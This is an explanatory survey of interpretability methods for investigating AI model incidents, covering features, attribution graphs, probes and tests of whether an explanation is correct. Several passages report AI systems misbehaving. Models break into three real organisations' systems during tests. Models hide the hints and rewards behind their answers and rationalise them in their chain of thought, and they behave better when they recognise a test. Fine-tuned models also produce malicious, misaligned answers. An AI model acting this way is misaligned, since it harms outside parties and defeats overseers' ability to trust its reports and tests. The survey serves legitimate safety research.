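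The history of a dataset written by a model can be more informative than its content. Feng and colleagues recommend that anyone auditing such data also consider how the developer will train on it, since the same sequences gave 3% under one method and 87% under another. An investigator should also ask which model wrote the data, under what system prompt, and whether that model and the new one started from the same base. Developers who kept records can answer these questions, then train a copy without the dataset to see whether the behaviour disappears.

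## Looking for the cause inside the model

Even a developer who has traced a behaviour to a dataset does not know what the data changed inside the model, or whether that change could also produce behaviours nobody has seen yet. To find out, investigators have to study the model's activations, which only the developer can record unless the model is open-weight.

### Why a single neuron is hard to read

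Neurons were the natural place to start. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2015 and 2016, researchers inspected small language networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

Neurons in modern language models more often respond to several concepts than to one. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) illustrates the usual explanation, superposition, with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 together stand for a cat, 1 and 3 for a chair, and 2 and 3 for bread. Anyone watching neuron 1 alone cannot tell a cat from a chair. Using pairs lets a model represent far more concepts than it has neurons, since 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs. But a text about a cat on a chair activates all three neurons, so it seems to be about bread as well. The arrangement therefore works only if few concepts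 occur at once, which is usually the case because a sentence mentions very few of the things it could.

In real models, a feature is typically a fixed pattern of activation across thousands of neurons, and the activations at any moment are roughly the sum of a few such patterns. Investigators see only the sum and have to work out the individual patterns from it.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons are readable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), quotes his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function, often with minor related ones, and that another 7% have two main functions. Some OpenAI staff called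 the work historic, while several interpretability researchers were much less enthusiastic. Mowshowitz considers it an important advance but warns that the figures people cited to show progress, a rise from 1.7% of neurons being interpretable to 90%, are not comparable.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, LessWrong, 2026) summarises further evidence from Goodfire. In models that use only part of their parameters for each token, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. Nobody outside the large companies knows whether this holds for their unpublished designs. Even if Cammarata's estimate is right, an investigator may care less about a neuron's main job than about its offshoots, because a rare behaviour could depend on one of them. The investigations described below all worked with features or similar patterns,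 not single neurons.

### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that investigators train to recover the features. It takes a list of activations x, converts it into a much longer list f, and tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each entry of f is the strength of one feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either absent or present to some degree. The weights Wₑ and bₑ detect the features, while W_d and b_d turn them back into x̂, an approximate copy of x. Each column of W_d is the recipe for one feature. Training adjusts all these weights to make the following quantity as small as possible:

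L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and its copy. The second term is a penalty that adds up the strengths of the features, weighted by λ. Suppose that using one more feature, at strength 2, would reduce the error by 3. If λ is 1, the feature adds 2 to the penalty and is worth using. If λ is 2, it adds 4, and training will leave it out. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy x almost perfectly with thousands of features that people can't interpret. The autoencoder could also lower the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking every f and enlarging the columns of W_d to match. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of the columns.

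After training, researchers label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, including descriptions that did not name it.

To test what a feature does, investigators can add more of it to the activations while the model runs:

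h′ = h + αd

Here h is the model's list of activations, d is the feature's recipe and α is the amount to add. A negative α suppresses the feature. Anthropic amplified the bridge feature and offered the altered model to the public for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, the model brought up the bridge in response to almost any query.

The copy x̂ is never exact. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so up to 35% was missing. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) measured how this loss affects the model. The researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with copies made from 16 million features, and the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. An investigator cannot assume the missing part is unimportant, because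 a concept that was rare in the autoencoder's training text may have no feature.

The labels lose information too. Astral Codex Ten describes how a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Researchers also choose λ and the number of features, and a larger autoencoder may split one broad feature into several narrow ones. Investigators therefore have to check a label before relying on it, using the methods in the next section.

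### From features to an attribution graph

A list of active features shows which concepts are present at one point in the model, but not how the model gets from one to another. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers published a method for tracing these connections in *Circuit Tracing*. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model that Anthropic was then selling.

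They first trained a substitute for the model's MLP steps, known as a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it has to predict the output of the MLP steps instead of copying its own input. Theirs had 30 million features. They then took a single prompt and recorded the original model's attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on each earlier one. Wherever the substitute's results differed from the original's, they added an error term to make up the difference. With the attention patterns and error terms held fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

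A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of feature s on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to feature t. The influences on t add up to its total input. In the resulting attribution graph, each feature is a point and each influence is an arrow. The researchers removed points and arrows that contributed little to the output and manually grouped features with related meanings.

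For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". A weaker path led directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", as though the model had also memorised the association.

The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppressed groups of features in Claude by setting them to a negative multiple of their original values. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that prepared it to name a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. They also replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

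Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured these effects, which made it harder to adjust their explanation to fit the results. They also warn that some agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because their procedure holds activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer. Direct effects before that layer are bound to match the graph, so a change in the model's final answer is much better evidence.

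### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. To identify the features involved, Lindsey and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. Some features responded to numbers of roughly a certain size, and others to numbers ending in a certain digit. The graph for 36 + 59 contains two parallel routes.

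| Route | What the features respond to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

Neither route is enough alone. The approximate route gives 92, which is off by three, and the last-digit route shows only that the answer ends in 5. Together they point to 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The step that combines 6 and 9 works like a memorised table, much as people remember that 6 + 9 is 15. Unlike the method taught in schools, the procedure has no step for carrying a 1.

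The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers also computed the graph for the answer, 95, in this conversation and found the same features as before. The model had described a correct way to add 36 and 59, but not the one it had used.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic because training strengthened whatever calculations gave the right answer. Nothing in that process requires the model's explanation to match its calculation. An investigator trying to explain a wrong sum would therefore learn little by asking the model whether it had forgotten to carry.

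The last-digit feature was also active in texts that contain no written sum. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year, 1995. If a journal's volume numbers go up by one each year, the year is the volume number plus a constant, and for *Polymer* that constant ends in 9. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that the model uses the same mechanism here as in written sums, because only the last digit changed, and it changed to the last digit of 9 + 9.

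Other models may use other procedures. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers on a helix, a curve that winds round while it rises. To find the last digit of 6 + 9 by rotation, divide a circle into ten steps of 36 degrees, so that 6 lies at 216 degrees and 9 at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, the same position as 180 degrees, or 5. A table of memorised digit pairs gives the same last digit as this rotation, and the two descriptions might even fit one model at different levels of detail. Still, an investigator should retest an explanation before applying it to another model.

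### A quarter of prompts, at a few hours each

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from those successes, and even there the graph captures only a small fraction of what the model does. They found features for a planned rhyme word before the line began in only about half of the rhyming couplets the model wrote. In the other half, either the model did not plan or the substitute had no feature for the planned word, and they cannot tell which from the graph.

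*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, estimates that analysing a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours. If every attempt took three hours and one in four succeeded, each useful explanation would take about 12 hours. Each graph also covers the choice of just one token. An agent involved in an incident may write 20,000 tokens, and graphing all of them at three hours each would take one person about 30 working years. Investigators therefore have to decide which few tokens matter before they begin, and they need a good record of what happened to do that.

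Researchers have extended the method since then. The original graphs took the attention patterns as given, so they could not show why the model drew on one earlier word rather than another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explained these patterns in terms of features and added them to the graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that builds graphs for popular open-weight models. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have used the approach to repeat and extend the original results, and have published their work on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

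Two pieces of work from 2026 aim more directly at reducing the hours involved. It is slow to amplify features one at a time to see which change the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026 reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether amplifying it will have an effect. The June edition describes sparse autoencoders that work with averages over a whole turn of a conversation, which leaves an investigator fewer items to read. Anthropic asks readers to treat both as preliminary experiments. Some groups also have AI models do the reading, which a later section covers.

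### Insecure code and a "toxic persona"

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, describes a harmful behaviour that had no known explanation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant writes code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as claims that AI should enslave humans, or malicious advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those eight questions. On a wider set of questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

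The researchers ran controls to find out what in the data mattered. A model fine-tuned on secure code behaved normally. So did a model trained on the same insecure code with the users' requests changed to say they needed it for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on the assistant giving flawed code to someone who had not asked for it. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request. The model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present.

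These experiments show what caused the behaviour in training, but not what changed inside the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for that change and reported it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had produced the same effect by training on wrong advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, which suggested the cause was not specific to code.

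They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activations of GPT-4o's base model. They then ran the same prompts through the model before and after the harmful fine-tuning and calculated how much each feature had changed:

Δᵢ = mean of fᵢ after − mean of fᵢ before

This left about 1,000 features that had risen most. The researchers amplified and suppressed them to find out which affected the behaviour. Several were related to personas, the kinds of character who could write a text. The strongest, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them.

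The persona account would explain why training on such a narrow task had such wide effects. Fiction and history contain many characters who harm people in more than one way. If training makes the model write more like such a character, its answers about politics and money will change as well as its code. The account also fits the finding about the computer security class, because a teacher who writes flawed code on request is not a villain. OpenAI reported that fine-tuning on only about 120 examples of secure code brought the misaligned answers back to zero.

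This is better evidence of a cause than OpenAI had in the goblin case, because here its researchers changed the suspected cause in both directions and the behaviour changed with it. But "toxic persona" is a human summary of the texts that activate a feature, and the experiments don't explain how each training example strengthened that feature. Amplifying a feature can also push the activations to values they would never reach in normal use.

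An investigator might sometimes have found the same clue with less work by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A "bad boy persona" was mentioned in the chain of thought of some of OpenAI's misaligned reasoning models. Reading this text takes minutes, so an investigator should do it first, but it did not always contain such clues.

### Turning activations into words

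Someone has to write a label for each feature, but several newer methods produce words directly. Two that Barez and colleagues survey, Patchscopes and LatentQA, use a language model to put activations into words. Patchscopes copies an activation into a second run of the model, with a prompt that asks for a description of it. LatentQA fine-tunes a copy of the model to answer questions about activations. Neuronfeed reports that Anthropic has since trained Claude to turn its activations into readable text, using what Anthropic calls natural language autoencoders. These rebuild each activation from a written description, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds it from a list of features.

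Such descriptions are much easier to read and believe than a graph. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay critical of the approach, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description, and that the model writing the description can produce false details. A fluent sentence about a hidden plan might come from the activation, or from patterns the describing model learned in training. Investigators should treat the sentence as a lead until they have changed the activation and seen the behaviour change with it.

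Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoid a separate translator. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. If someone changed one number in the activations at layer ℓ, the final layer's activations would shift slightly, both at the same token and at later ones. A table of derivatives, the Jacobian, records all these small effects. The researchers averaged the table over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

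J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final layer's list at the same token or a later one. Multiplying h_ℓ by J_ℓ estimates the average effect of h_ℓ on the final layer. The model itself uses the remaining operations to produce an answer. The norm step rescales the list, W_U converts it into one score per vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The readout is the top few words. Averaging over many prompts separates what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one particular text.

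When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it wrote only the count, but the readout also contained "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few such word patterns can describe. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, the model could also still recall simple facts and use correct grammar. The J-space therefore seems to be involved in only some of the model's processing, though this may well include much of what an investigator wants to know about.

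The most useful results for an investigator come from tests of misbehaviour. The readout contained "reward" and "bias" in a model that the researchers had trained to exploit a scoring model's biases, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. These models are a fair test of whether the lens can find a known problem, but they don't show how often it would find an unknown one. In other tests, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout although the model had not written that the situation looked like a test. When the researchers removed the corresponding patterns, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had previously behaved well, which shows that its good behaviour had partly depended on recognising the test.

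The lens covers only concepts that a single token can express, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. Its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. A word such as "panic" in a readout summarizes an activation's likely effect on later text, but does not fully explain why the model acted.

### Internals in the investigation of real incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The company later published an alignment assessment of these incidents, and another of an incident during cyber testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's interpretability team put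 significant effort into both assessments. In October, the company published a report on other unintended actions it had observed during evaluations and internal use.

Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of its situation led to the decision. In a misconfigured test, an obvious question is whether the model treated the real organisation as part of the exercise. If it did, the developer mainly needs to fix the test and make real systems recognisable. But if the model registered that the target was real and continued, the developer has a problem with the model that a better test environment won't solve.

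A readout such as "fake" at the moment of the decision would support the first explanation but not prove it, because a model can represent a possibility without acting on it. The investigators would need to return the model to the same point, suppress the representation, and repeat the run enough times to see whether the rate of attack changes. They would also want to try adding a representation of the target as real.

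Outsiders cannot repeat any of this work on a closed model unless the developer gives them access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Goodfire, will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

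### Why two leading teams changed their aims

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability originally aimed to take a whole model apart and describe how its pieces work together. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, no longer considered this realistic by July 2025, when he spoke to Robert Wiblin for a podcast. He hoped instead for methods that would detect about 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, with other safety techniques covering what those methods miss.

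In December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their whole team had changed course, partly because sparse autoencoders had given disappointing results on practical tasks. The team would choose problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and prefer those where interpretability researchers have an advantage over others. It would measure progress by experiments on proxy tasks, which are problems that researchers can test on today's models and that resemble the ones they worry about in future.

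*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk that Nanda gave the next day, opens with an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in tests for misbehaviour, but it often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic's researchers found activation patterns linked to this recognition, suppressed them and ran the tests again, and misbehaviour increased somewhat. They made the test results more informative with a simple comparison of activations in realistic and artificial situations, without needing a complete map of the model.

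Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team now prioritises work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the growing number of incidents that need explaining. Another is that the simpler method, reading a model's written reasoning, may be getting worse. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning in their activations, investigators will need tools that can read those activations, and will need them before anyone has a complete theory.

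A commenter under the DeepMind post disagrees, arguing that researchers can rarely say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have planned their work around its applications, least of all with a ten-year limit. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that once a team compares its methods with ones that need fewer resources and never look inside the model, it will keep whatever scores best on the chosen task and drop work that would have improved understanding. Cammarata's study of neurons may be an example of the work that could be lost, since it took months and addressed a question that many researchers considered settled.

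The best argument for the older aim concerns behaviours that nobody has thought to test. Testingthewaters recalls that early researchers hoped to anticipate the safety problems of future models as well as explain known ones. A method built for one question can help establish that a model recognised a particular test. But only something close to a complete description could support the claim that a model contains no hidden trigger, because that claim covers everything in the model.

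But sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs have not come close to producing such a description of any large model, and a company that has to explain an incident this month cannot wait for one, so the two teams' choice is reasonable for that purpose. It would be a worse choice for the field if every team made it, because the narrower tools depend on ideas about features and superposition that came from the older programme. Anthropic has kept some of that work going, and Lindsey's list of current research still includes the basic science of how models think and generalise.

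## Checking whether an explanation is correct

An explanation can fit everything an investigator has seen and still be false. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained a language model to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, then had AI agents investigate it. The agents could read summaries of the model's conversations that described the rising enthusiasm directly, but they misread it as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The guess was reasonable, since chatbots often flatter people and flattery sounds cheerful, but a developer who acted on it would have corrected the wrong behaviour.

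Explanations of what happens inside a model carry the same risk, and readers are less likely to notice the error. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often show that their explanations are understandable but pay less attention to whether they match what the model computes, which "rewards explanations that are persuasive rather than faithful." Many papers also present selected examples without saying how often the method failed, so a clear diagram of one success is weak evidence that the method will work in another case.

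### Questions a non-specialist can ask

Suppose a shop's AI assistant responds to 40 of every 1,000 complaints by promising refunds it isn't authorised to give. The supplier blames the line "keep the customer happy" in the system prompt. The shop can test this claim without knowing anything about neural networks.

| Question | Test | Result that would support the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Does removing the cause remove the behaviour (necessity)? | Delete the line and send the same complaints again | Few or no promises |
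| Does adding the cause produce the behaviour (sufficiency)? | Add the line to an assistant that rarely promises refunds | Many more promises |
| Does the explanation predict new cases? | Write down in advance which untried requests will trigger promises | Better predictions than people make without the explanation |
| Does it beat a simple baseline? | Delete a different line of similar length | A much smaller drop |
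| Does it hold elsewhere? | Repeat the tests with reworded complaints and the next model version | Similar results |

If deleting the line reduces the promises from 40 to 8, Barez and colleagues' necessity score is:

1 − (rate without the cause / rate with it) = 1 − 8/40 = 0.8

Something else caused the other eight promises. A partial score like this is normal. According to Barez and colleagues, when researchers trace a behaviour to a set of components inside a model, those components typically explain 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. The set is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

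A drop from 40 to 35 would mean little, because chance alone can easily move a count of 40 by about 12 in either direction. It also wouldn't rule out the line as a cause. If the shop's refund policy also encourages generosity, either text might be enough on its own to cause the promises, and deleting one would change nothing. The same happens inside models when other components compensate for one that researchers have disabled.

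The sufficiency test identifies causes that work only in combination with others. The Qwen model named wolves when its system prompt called it ChatGPT, and removing that line mostly stopped this, so the line passed the necessity test. But the line had no such effect on the model before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning was also part of the explanation.

Predictions are harder to fit to the evidence afterwards if the investigator writes them down first. Some should cover cases where the explanation implies that the behaviour will not occur. If a tendency to please customers causes a shop's AI assistant to promise refunds, the assistant should also offer unauthorised discounts, but it should not promise a refund to a journalist who asks how refunds work. Barez and colleagues measure an explanation's usefulness by how much it improves people's predictions. If the shop's staff guess 60% of new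 cases correctly without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 25 percentage points.

### Five dimensions, applied to the "toxic persona"

Barez and colleagues propose a fuller check for claims about a model's internals. It has five dimensions, and they recommend that researchers report the results for all five, including unfavourable ones. OpenAI researchers' claim that a "toxic persona" feature drives emergent misalignment is a good test case because it has better evidence than most such claims.

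| Dimension | What it measures | Question about the "toxic persona" |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the scores that a method gives to components match their real effects | Do the features that rose most in fine-tuning also change behaviour most? |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the components account for | How many misaligned answers remain without this feature? |
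| Stability | Whether the finding survives changes that shouldn't matter | Would a second autoencoder, trained from other random starting values, contain the same feature? |
| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Do misaligned answers follow the feature up and down, while other abilities stay the same? |
| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people understand and predict the model | Would two people who saw the same texts both call the feature a toxic persona? |

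The evidence for the claim is strongest on causal validity, because misaligned answers became more or less common as OpenAI's researchers strengthened or weakened the feature. They also reported that the feature's activity helps predict whether a model will show the behaviour.

This is not quite the sufficiency test that Barez and colleagues define, in which researchers leave only the suspected components working normally and give everything else reference values. A single feature couldn't write a sentence under those conditions. Another of their measures suits the case better, with a small adaptation to compare two models:

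recovery = (M_added − M_normal) / (M_misaligned − M_normal)

M is the share of misaligned answers. In an invented example, M is 0% for the normal model, 20% for the fine-tuned model, and 12% for the normal model with the feature added, so the feature recovers 0.6 of the difference. If researchers add the feature at several times its natural strength, recovery might rise above 1. That would show that the feature can cause misaligned answers, but not that it caused most of them in the fine-tuned model.

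It is easy to forget to check specificity, which is how far a change affects only the behaviour being explained. A change that damages the whole model will also reduce its misaligned answers, because a model that writes nonsense gives no harmful advice. Barez and colleagues calculate specificity by dividing the effect on the behaviour in question by the sum of the effects on all the behaviours tested. If suppressing the feature cuts misaligned answers and correct arithmetic by 15 points each, and affects no other behaviour tested, its specificity is 0.5. They also recommend disabling the same number of randomly chosen components, to see how much damage any such change would do.

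An explanation based on one feature is incomplete. OpenAI's researchers found several persona features that affected the behaviour, so "the model acquired a toxic persona" simplifies their result. The explanation's stability has partial support, since fine-tuning on insecure code and on wrong advice about health or cars had the same effect. The label "toxic persona" is the least certain part of the claim.

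Few investigations will score well on all five dimensions, and some will never measure them all. Barez and colleagues concede that a full evaluation may require too many resources for a large study, that studies with people are slow, and that any threshold for success is somewhat arbitrary. Readers can still ask about each dimension and note which ones the developer's report leaves out.

### When a simple method works better

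The baseline question has done particular damage to sparse autoencoders, the networks that split a model's activations into features. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether the features could help with a practical job, detecting that a user wants to do harm. They compared them with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools available:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the model's list of activations. Researchers take prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless and adjust the weights w and the constant b until the score separates the two groups. They can do this without knowing what any single activation stands for.

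The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 examples, using a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 model. They then tested the probes on 3,850 examples of other kinds, including new jailbreaks, which are texts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. Some examples looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding question in capital letters. The team expected features to do well on these unfamiliar cases, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should ignore accidental details.

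The plain linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar examples. A detector that used a single feature couldn't separate even the examples it was trained on. A detector that combined about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the plain probe on unfamiliar examples. Further training of the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's copy of the activations, instead of the originals, also did significantly worse on unfamiliar examples, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent.

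Smith and colleagues then made fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Their own experiment mattered less to them than the accumulation of such results, as other groups had also failed to beat simple methods at making models forget information or at steering their behaviour. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, researchers on one of these parallel projects write that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly misled them at first, and that the improvements disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, their paper, reports that autoencoders occasionally did better than simple methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of such methods brought no consistent gain.

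The tools did help DeepMind's team with one task, cleaning the data. Features revealed accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences before the comparison. Otherwise the linear probe might have learned to detect brackets. The team thinks it could probably have found the problem by other means, given more time.

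Features may still be useful for explaining an incident. A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to find, and an investigator who doesn't yet know the cause has none. Smith and colleagues still expected autoencoders to help with this kind of exploration. But the results undermine the assumption that a feature with a convincing label must be the best available description of what the model represents. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, DeepMind later advised starting with prompting, probes and the chain of thought, and adding complexity only if these failed.

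### Information that the model does not use

Linear probes can mislead investigators in a different way. A probe can recover information from the activations that the model may never use. For example, if a prompt ends in a bracket, the activations will very likely reflect this, and a probe may detect it almost every time, even though the bracket may have no influence on whether the model refuses.

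The same problem affects some methods that turn activations into words. One of the oldest, the logit lens, converts a middle layer's activations directly into word scores, as if the model had stopped there. Barez and colleagues point out that the resulting words show at most what an observer can recover from an activation, not what the later layers do with it.

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to remove it. If d is the direction that a probe relies on, scaled to length 1, they can subtract that part of the activations:

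h′ = h − (h · d)d

If removing a direction doesn't change the model's behaviour, the information in that direction probably wasn't responsible, although the model may have a second copy elsewhere. If the behaviour does change, researchers should also remove a random direction to check whether any damage of that size would have the same effect. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach to BERT, an early language model, and found that how accurately a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model depended on it.

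If a probe finds "this system is real" in the activations of an agent that broke into a company's servers, the developer still doesn't know whether a clearer warning would have stopped the attack.

### What the model says about itself

A model's own account of its behaviour is the easiest evidence to get, but it is a product of the same training as everything else the model writes. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, explained a sum using the textbook method, though it had done the sum another way. To find out how often such accounts leave out the real cause, researchers need cases where they already know the cause.

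Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) used hints to create such cases. Researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint at one answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

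The researchers also trained models in settings where choosing a wrong answer suggested by a hint earned a reward. The models learned to take the reward in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often argued that the wrong answer was right. An investigator who read only that argument would have looked for a mistake in the model's knowledge and missed that the reward had caused the answer.

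Artificial hints may exaggerate the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports a test that used ordinary questions instead. Models answered "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some systematically said yes to both, or no to both, and gave coherent-sounding reasons each time. At least one of the two arguments must have been a rationalisation. The rate of these contradictions was 13% for the worst commercial model, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek's R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode.

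Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed one test of honesty about its reasoning 75% of the time and another almost never. The first test measures whether the model leaves out a hint, which takes no effort. The second measures whether it defends both sides of a comparison, which requires it to write something false. If a chain of thought doesn't mention a cause, that is therefore weak evidence that the cause was absent. What the text does contain is more informative, especially if the model can't do the task without writing out the steps, because the answer then has to depend on the text in some way.

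That second condition is becoming less common, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 need to write out their steps less often. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor. A chain of thought from these models may still be accurate, but it is less likely to be complete.

Newer models also recognise tests more often, and their output doesn't always show it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports significant reasoning about tests and grading that the models did not always put into words. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in November, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, stated more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this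 makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic used an AI investigator with interpretability tools to examine its models' internal workings as well as their words in transcripts of behavioural tests. An AI judge then rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the tools' readouts connected an awareness of being tested to something the model did. A score of 6 or more meant a connection to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

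The criticism is fair, because a connection in a readout is not enough to establish a cause. Anthropic knows how to run the missing test, since its system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes experiments that inhibit the internal representation of being tested. If doing this to Mythos 5.2 increased misbehaviour, readers would know that its test results understate misbehaviour and have some idea of by how much.

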